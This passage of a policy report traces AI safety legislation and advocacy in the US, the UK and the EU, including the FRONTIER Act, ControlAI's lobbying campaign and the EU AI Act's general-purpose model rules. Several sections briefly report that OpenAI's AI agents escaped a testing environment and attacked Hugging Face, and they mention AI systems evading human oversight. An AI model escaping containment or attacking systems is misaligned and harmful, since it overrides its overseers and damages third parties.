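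Safeguards are adequate if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would need expected benefits worth more than $100 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability reliably, so the judgement would depend heavily on the verifier's methods. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved failed this test, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

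The FRONTIER Act therefore contains something close to the public outcome that Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to meet, which California left out of SB 813. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praised the federal bill. Unlike the three state laws on frontier AI, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

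The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November but had not left committee. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Eleven bills carrying most of the rest of the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee by then, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

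*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any version not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Dropping Obernolte might make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House, but the bill would lose the Republican author whose support could matter most in the Senate and to Trump.

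### From the July attack to the September talks

The FRONTIER Act appeared in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, cited the escape in Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The incident gave her a strong argument, but it can't be the reason the bill was written, because a draft had already been published in June.

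Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and emailed congressional offices to urge action. The next day, Semafor reported that Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill. People involved in the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to LaCasse.

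The timing gives their account some support, because the attack on Hugging Face had been public for seven weeks without producing a bipartisan Senate bill. But negotiators had a reason to connect their work to that week's biggest story. OpenAI's appeal came at almost the same time, so its separate effect is hard to estimate. OpenAI also had its own interests to protect, since Senator Josh Hawley was preparing to investigate its role in the attack.

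The senators discussed a duty of care for frontier developers, the kind of rule Newsom had rejected in SB 1047. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they also considered letting the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had tried to block state AI laws without offering any federal safety rules.

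Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough, suggesting that he would not sign a new law (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Two days later a coalition including ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that would leave states free to go further (ARI, 2026). The last demand conflicted with the preemption under discussion. It may have made Democrats less willing to compromise, but there is no public evidence that it ended the talks.

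Congress also had little time. The House planned to sit for only one week before the November election, although 107 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel its recess. By 16 September the window to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar told the same reporters that their talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

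In Kingdon's terms, politicians had recognised the problem and the political mood had shifted, but the senators had no finished proposal. Obernolte and Trahan had one in the House, though it was waiting for a hearing. An agreed text in both chambers might have saved several weeks, but it would still have needed Trump's signature.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has described his approach as "self-policing".

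Everett and Gold reported the Senate standstill before dawn that day, so the signing cannot have caused it. But the senators may have known that an accord was coming, and some may have preferred to wait.

The incidents and Coxon's warning help explain why the White House and the companies wanted to be seen acting in September, but not why the result was voluntary. Trump opposed new legislation, and the companies could sign the accord without giving regulators any power over them. Advocates got a promise of audits, but not the legal duty their letter demanded. The preferences of Trump and the companies therefore explain the accord's content better than the advocates' campaign does.

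### Congress after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. An AI safety law will probably need Republican support even in a Democratic Congress, which strengthens the former CAIP staff's case for sponsors from both parties.

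Some Republicans seem willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, and Cruz hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to create a select committee on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants one, but the heads of existing committees may resist losing control of the subject, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a similar plan.

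In a September poll by the Associated Press (AP) and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the AP that public interest and pressure from new state laws had made her more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year earlier. If she is right about the state laws, the senators who removed the moratorium in 2025 also preserved one of the main reasons for Congress to act.

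## A briefing campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments worldwide to prohibit superintelligent AI. Since late 2024, its staff have briefed members of Parliament one at a time about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and have asked each to take a public position. They concentrated on members who are not ministers, although advocates have good reason to focus on ministers, since a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants and block the rest.

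### From a cold email to a public statement

Leticia García Martínez leads the briefings. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she started by looking for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow. Emailing politicians with no known interest worked better than she expected. She follows up repeatedly when nobody answers, and at the end of each meeting she asks which colleague to talk to next.

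A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez starts by handing the politician a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If she made the claim herself, as a stranger from a campaign group, she would have to prove it. Once the politician has read the names, García Martínez explains what worries the signatories. Most of the politicians she met had used AI only for simple tasks, and few had staff with time to research it.

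She then asks the politician to sign ControlAI's own statement, which has three short paragraphs. The first refers to the experts' warning about extinction. The second contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems that would "compromise national and global security". The third calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. A politician could sign the statement without expecting AI to cause extinction or supporting a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI began to press for later.

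ControlAI publishes the signatories' names and encourages them to speak or write publicly about superintelligence. Finally, it advises supporters on questions to ministers, debates, amendments and bills.

### What the figures count

The fullest figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, 16 months after ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians, 125 had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About three of its nine to fifteen staff worked on the UK parliamentary campaign. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and could not vote on bills at Westminster.

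According to the evaluation, 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting signed after one. The rate excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting started. At that rate, 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 people signed some other way. ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that British subscribers sent to politicians. Many of the others may have signed on a colleague's recommendation.

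The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to meet. They were probably more open to arguments about AI risk than those who didn't reply, so ControlAI could not expect half of Parliament to sign.

### Slow growth, then introductions

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters felt they were taking a risk alone. The number of supporters rose steadily from about ten to between 40 and 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

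Her figures support part of this account. In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed, which is about 23 of the first 70. If 78 of 160 had signed a year later, about 55 of the 90 people briefed in between did so, or 61 per cent. Supporters' introductions could explain the increase, but so could her greater experience, and she also mentions the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

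The faster growth apparently did not last. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after about a year, and had 125 in early May. It gained about five supporters a month over that period, down from an average of about eight in the first year. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 125". The campaign may have run short of willing politicians, or its staff may have turned from collecting signatures to promoting legislation.

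García Martínez advises advocates to make the same argument to every party, because politicians will notice if the message changes and stop trusting them. She also recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise. She recalls that when an MP offered to queue for coffee before a short meeting, she worried about the time. Her colleague accepted, and told her afterwards that an advocate who rushes through the talking points looks like a salesperson.

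She learned to make specific requests after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up possible next steps early in the conversation. She also suggests deciding in advance which parts of a policy are essential, so that an advocate doesn't lose the whole proposal over a detail. British politicians are polite, so she ignores compliments and judges a meeting by whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event.

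This advice comes from one person's experience, and nobody has compared advocates who follow it with similar advocates who don't. ControlAI did test one piece of advice. The staffers and MPs who first saw its statement said that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word and politicians signed.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures was a good result, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found and that works with ControlAI. They disclosed these ties, let ControlAI comment on a draft and invited criticism. They concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top of the group in speed, and that funding more of it would probably be among the most cost-effective ways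 to reduce the risk of extinction.

Only three of the eight campaigns offer a fairly close comparison. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to support a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought a climate law. The evaluation's totals give these yearly averages:

| Campaign | Westminster politicians a year | MPs only, a year | Westminster politicians per parliamentary staff member a year |
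|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 70 | about 35 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

If all 125 signatories count, ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, more than the People's Pledge, which won over 87 MPs in about 12 months. If only the 93 at Westminster count, ControlAI's rate falls to 70 a year, below that of the People's Pledge. Among MPs alone, ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would lower the Westminster rate to about 56 a year.

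The last column also weakens the claim that ControlAI achieved its result with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament and may have recruited more politicians per person than ControlAI did. The ranges are wide because the staff numbers are estimates.

Some of these differences favour ControlAI unfairly, and others count against it. Campaigns often recruit their keenest supporters first, so Zero Hour's average over five and a half years may understate its pace in the first 16 months. But signing the Big Ask's parliamentary motion was a smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's support within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed a majority for a referendum.

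According to the evaluation, the novelty of extinction risk was a handicap for ControlAI. The novelty may also have helped, since politicians could sign before their parties had taken opposing positions on it. Jacobson and colleagues found this kind of early agreement among American legislators.

The remaining five campaigns are too different to rank. One signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, another collected pledges from voters, and two others built up their membership over 15 and 40 years. The fifth, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, was a group of Conservative MPs who recruited colleagues.

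The comparison looks least favourable to ControlAI when it includes results. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began and later became law. The evaluation also says that the People's Pledge contributed to constitutional change, and acknowledges that this was a much bigger success than ControlAI's so far. Its conclusion about cost-effectiveness therefore depends on laws that ControlAI's supporters have not yet secured.

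### An amendment and a bill

The supporters did get superintelligence discussed in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them specifically on an international moratorium. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help and proposed it in March.

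Under the amendment, a minister could order a data centre or AI system to be shut down in an emergency that threatened essential services, national security or many lives. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* adds that data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement supported it.

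Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September.

ControlAI had also written a bill and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to introduce it. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, with possible prison sentences, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

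The bill sets no compute threshold and defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for it. Nobody could easily test for this ability before such a system existed, so much would depend on the bill's controls on "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes as resources or inputs that could contribute to building one.

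Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without the government's support. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter still shows that many parliamentarians would support more than the original statement. It had about three-quarters as many signatories as the statement, which 93 parliamentarians had signed by May, though they may not all be the same people.

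When the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation drew politicians' attention to the subject, ControlAI, unlike Cruz and Klobuchar in the US Senate, had a finished text, but it lacked a government willing to adopt it.

### Who meets ministers

The evaluation compares ControlAI's access to ministers with the AI industry's, using official records from October 2024 to December 2025. Ministers across all departments had at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry or groups in favour of AI, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy, ministers had 314 such meetings with industry or groups in favour of AI and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

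lgonza and the co-author put the department's ratio of industry to non-industry voices at 8.7 to 1. But 314 divided by 28 is about 11, so they must have used a different count for the ratio. Either figure shows that ministers at this department heard far more often from industry.

The records omit meetings with special advisers and other MPs, informal contacts, and most work by companies' own lobbying staff, so they probably understate the industry's access. They also don't show what a meeting achieved. Ministers have to meet companies about ordinary matters such as investment, and a meeting about a new data centre has little to do with extinction risk. The count of meetings is also not a fair test of ControlAI's effort, most of which went into Parliament. But it does show a weakness in ControlAI's strategy, because ministers decide whether the government supports an amendment or bill.

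### What the government had accepted by December

In the autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the necessary data centres and energy, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer says Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright law does not ban training. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, but they risk a civil lawsuit if they copy other material.

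The government's position began to change within weeks. On 12 October it promised to consider strengthening the cyber security bill against AI systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan now said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed its own amendment, meant to improve understanding of AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

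On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems might build their successors without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for an international "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. He wants countries to agree that:

- people must be able to control AI systems, notice problems and intervene
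- developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks
- AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the government's AI Security Institute. He did not announce a ban on superintelligence or an emergency shutdown power, and the cyber security bill had not yet become law.

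ControlAI's influence on this change is hard to establish. Its staff had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, but Burnham took office only in July. Shortly before he spoke to the committee, the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack, which he believed AI tools had enabled, and the AI Security Institute wrote a letter about growing risks. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits the attack and the letter with getting his attention. These two events fit the timing better than a briefing campaign that had been running for two years.

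The campaign may have had more effect on the cyber security bill. Sobel's amendment raised the danger of AI escaping human control seven months before the government said it would examine that risk through the same legislation. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and the government's own experts could have recognised the risk from that attack. Drafts or correspondence from officials who worked on the October announcement could show whether they used Sobel's text. ControlAI's part in Sobel's own proposals is much clearer, because it helped write his amendment and drafted his bill.

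### Whether to talk about extinction

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, thinks advocates should say openly that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that governments should prohibit it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he rejects AI company heads' calls to "pace" development because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly would not remove the threat. García Martínez adds that a politician who supports a proposal without knowing the advocate's real reason for it cannot defend it to colleagues, and may feel deceived on learning that reason.

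In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve aims governments already have. Better monitoring of AI capabilities, for example, helps a government spot economic opportunities as well as dangers, and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks is worthwhile whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. She insists that the benefit to those other aims must be real. She would also keep arguing for AI safety directly and prepare stronger policies for when governments’ interest returns, so her disagreement with ControlAI is mostly about emphasis.

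ControlAI's campaign uses more varied arguments than Miotti's article suggests. Its bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security. Sobel presented the bill as a way to "take back control", a slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's AI capabilities. These arguments appeal to politicians who care about security, sovereignty or industry but have never thought much about extinction.

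The signatures show that a campaign can mention extinction and still win support across parties, but not whether a milder statement would have won more. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing which of two statements to offer at each meeting. With 80 meetings for each statement, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22-percentage-point difference in the share who sign, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

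The measures ministers have accepted so far look more like Whittlestone's list than ControlAI's. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The cyber security bill deals with preparing for attacks. Ministers were already working on cyber security, so they might have done these things without any advocate.

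Judging by the British record, advocates who want incident reporting or better testing are better off starting from what ministers already want. Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence, so he has less to gain from that approach. Governments can improve their cyber defences for many reasons, but few would prohibit superintelligence unless they believed it was exceptionally dangerous, so he has to persuade them of that at some point.

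## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

ControlAI had to find a politician to introduce its bill in Parliament against the government's opposition. Safety groups in Brussels had an easier start, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI law in April 2021. The proposed AI Act regulated AI according to its use, so a company screening job applicants with AI would have strict duties, while one filtering spam would have almost none. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which other companies can build into thousands of products, but the EU added one before adopting the Act in 2024.

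The Commission's proposals become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. In the Council, national governments negotiate under a presidency that passes to another country every six months. Negotiators for all three institutions settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

### Who noticed the gap

In an August 2021 consultation, the Future of Life Institute and others warned that the proposed AI Act did not address general-purpose AI, according to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk leads the institute's European policy work. The Commission at first saw no need even to define the term, because the law regulated only high-risk uses, according to Council minutes published by Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns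 against corporate lobbying, obtained the minutes.

Slovenia's presidency added general-purpose AI to a Council text in November 2021. France's presidency went further in 2022 and proposed that developers of such systems check their own compliance with a lighter set of rules. The Commission now supported including these systems.

The institute's warning came three months before Slovenia's text, so the timing is consistent with its claim to have influenced the Council. But other groups gave the same warning, and there is no public evidence that Slovenian officials acted on any of these warnings. Uuk also has a stake in this account because he worked on these provisions.

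Besides giving warnings, safety groups proposed definitions of general-purpose AI systems. The definition would determine which companies had duties under the Act. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites several definitions, including one that The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published in 2022.

Google and Microsoft wanted those duties to fall on the companies that adapt a model for a particular purpose. Google told the Commission that developers of general-purpose systems would find some of the rules "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The Council's Czech presidency had proposed applying the full high-risk duties to general-purpose systems with high-risk uses, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). In September 2022 the US government sent the presidency a paper making much the same argument as the two companies.

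The Council's final position accepted that developers should have some duties, but left the Commission to decide which ones, at least 18 months later. Schyns thinks lobbying probably contributed to the delay. The minutes show that governments had disagreed since May about whether to cover these systems at all, so they may have postponed the question simply because they could not settle it.

### What ChatGPT changed

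The Council was a week from finishing its text when OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter in the Commission, recounted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* The release therefore cannot be why the Council included general-purpose AI.

In February 2023, Schyns wrote that it was "already clear" that the EU would put off the question of general-purpose AI. According to a note in Parliament's working draft, the subject would be treated separately. By June, Parliament had adopted Article 28b, which set binding duties for all "foundation models", regardless of how they were used. A well-informed critic had not foreseen this four months earlier, which suggests that something important changed in between. Because Schyns wrote before Parliament acted, the failed prediction is stronger evidence of a change than an account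 written in hindsight.

ChatGPT's popularity was the most obvious change, but advocates were active too. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in training. MediaWell records that researchers led by the AI Now Institute and others issued a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against exempting general-purpose AI. Mazzini and Uuk both think ChatGPT made the issue urgent, but they disagree about the quality of the result. Mazzini recalls "enormous time pressure" and talk of "apocalyptic scenarios", and blames both for some of the Act's faults. Uuk sees the same months as a successful adaptation to new technology.

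### Who met members of Parliament

Schyns examined 35,287 lobbying meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had published by January 2023. She found 1,012 meetings, with 551 lobbyists, whose descriptions mentioned AI or a parliamentary committee on it. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of these meetings, and academics, think tanks and civil society groups for about a quarter. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18.

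The Future of Life Institute does not appear in the top ten, so it had nine recorded meetings at most. Parliament adopted Article 28b, which would have been unlikely if influence simply followed the number of meetings. The corporate share of meetings rose to 66 per cent in 2023, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Parliament adopted its toughest text that same year, and companies probably sought more meetings because it was threatening to regulate them.

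The count also leaves out many meetings. Most members could choose whether to report theirs, and members of one far-right group reported none on AI. Members' assistants did not have to report any. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers because they "do the drafting". The records may therefore miss the meetings most useful to lobbyists.

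Two of these staff members became well known. Kai Zenner negotiated technical details for Axel Voss, a German conservative. According to IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*, Laura Caroli was lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two chief negotiators on the Act. She later co-wrote the CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules.

### France, Germany and Italy object

On 24 October 2023, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November, France and Germany asked for the rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team reportedly ended the meeting early. Zenner told the IAPP, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10 per cent chance.

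Eight days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI a year and a half earlier. One explanation for its reversal is Mistral, a French AI developer founded in April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company had only 22 employees but met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act within about two months of being founded. Its representatives also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, was invited to the same dinner and wrote that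 Macron announced something based on what Polu had said a week earlier.

Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. In office, he said that Europe needed more AI regulation, even if that meant its rules differed from America's. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies warning that the Act would damage European competitiveness. The French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and some French senators criticised his position as a conflict of interest.

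In Germany, the AI company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models. The German government took up this argument, which appears in the joint paper.

This match is weaker evidence of the companies' influence than it looks. Google had made almost the same argument in 2022, as had several groups in Parliament, so the governments could have taken it from many places. The German economy ministry also had its own reasons to promote AI. An internal memo from April 2023, before that run of meetings, advised the ministry to become "visible" in the field. Italy signed the paper although neither company was Italian.

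*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a 2020 Commission consultation. Every type of organisation supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about AI and wanted looser rules than other organisations did, and this gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The study did not measure whether organisations got what they wanted, but its results suggest that a dispute about AI and competitiveness was likely in France and Germany even without particularly skilled lobbyists.

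*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, credits the start-ups with more influence. It uses process tracing to examine why EU institutions resisted large American companies until June 2023 but compromised by December. Wang concludes that European start-ups had better access, seemed more credible and shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

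The two groups of companies are hard to separate, though. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing it for them.

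### The compromise

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to oppose dropping the rules, as Verfassungsblog (2023) reports. Parliament's negotiators prepared several possible compromises. The institutions reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties in the law | All foundation models, including open-source ones | None | All general-purpose models, with lighter duties for most open-source ones |
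| Main duties | Reduce risks to fundamental rights, check training data for bias, limit environmental impact | Publish information about models under a code of conduct | Provide technical documentation, respect copyright law, summarise training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None; the same rules for all | None | Test models, report serious incidents, protect them from cyberattack |
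| Penalties | Binding law | Only after repeated breaches of the code | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The scope of the law also changed between proposal and adoption. In 2022 the Greens and the Left wanted to treat any AI system as high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate". The ECR, a conservative group, proposed that general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only," come under the law. The adopted definition of a general-purpose model, which CMS quotes, covers a model that "displays significant generality". The law therefore applies to developers because their models are general, which the ECR opposed, but it doesn't treat the models as high-risk for that reason, although the Greens and the Left wanted it to.

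The three governments had wanted no rules for models in the law, but the deal made them accept binding duties and fines. Parliament lost most of the duties on fundamental rights it had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory regards the deal as a victory for the companies, and Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable". The governments' November paper can't be the reason only the most powerful models face the strictest duties, because negotiators were already discussing tiers in October. It probably had more effect on what those duties contain.

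The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) predicted that this threshold would catch only the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Caroli and Mehta cite May 2026 estimates that about 18 models had passed it. Companies that accepted the threshold because it seemed to cover very few models may have accepted more regulation than they realised.

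### Expertise, staff ties and timing

Timing best explains why the rules became strong. Before ChatGPT's release, the Council had planned to decide on most of them later. Six months after the release, Parliament wanted binding duties for every foundation model. The advocates' main argument had hardly changed since 2021, so better arguments cannot explain the change. In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had proposals when the policy window opened.

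Their preparation probably affected what Parliament could write in a few months. Members could choose from existing definitions and draw on two years of debate about whether to regulate the developer of a model or the company that adapts it. Without that work, they might have run out of time or written a much vaguer article. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has published a drafting history of Article 28b detailed enough to test it.

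Ties to parliamentary staff are harder to assess. Table.Media's *Kai Zenner the AI influencer* reports that Zenner came 13th on Politico's 2023 list of influential people in Brussels, but that ranking doesn't show that he changed any particular clause. Staff could prepare compromises between trilogues but could not make the French or German government accept them, so at that stage access to heads of government mattered more than access to the people drafting the text.

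### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for the most capable models only in general terms. It required the Commission's new AI Office to arrange a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance until European technical standards exist. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of a law.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed a May deadline and finished on 10 July. The chairs wrote the text, and participants could comment on it. Participants could not vote against a draft, as they could in an ISO committee, so anyone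 who objected had to persuade the chairs or put pressure on the Commission.

Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was addressed to them. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which claimed that the workshops gave Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The complaint does not establish that these conflicts existed, and neither claim shows who changed a particular measure.

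The most disputed change concerned which risks developers must assess. The third draft put discrimination and threats to privacy on an optional list, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Benifei and other current and former lawmakers protested to the Commission that month. Fortune (2025) reported their warning that developers with extreme political views could distort European elections if assessing these risks became voluntary. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes them as calling it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" for a code to reinterpret a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

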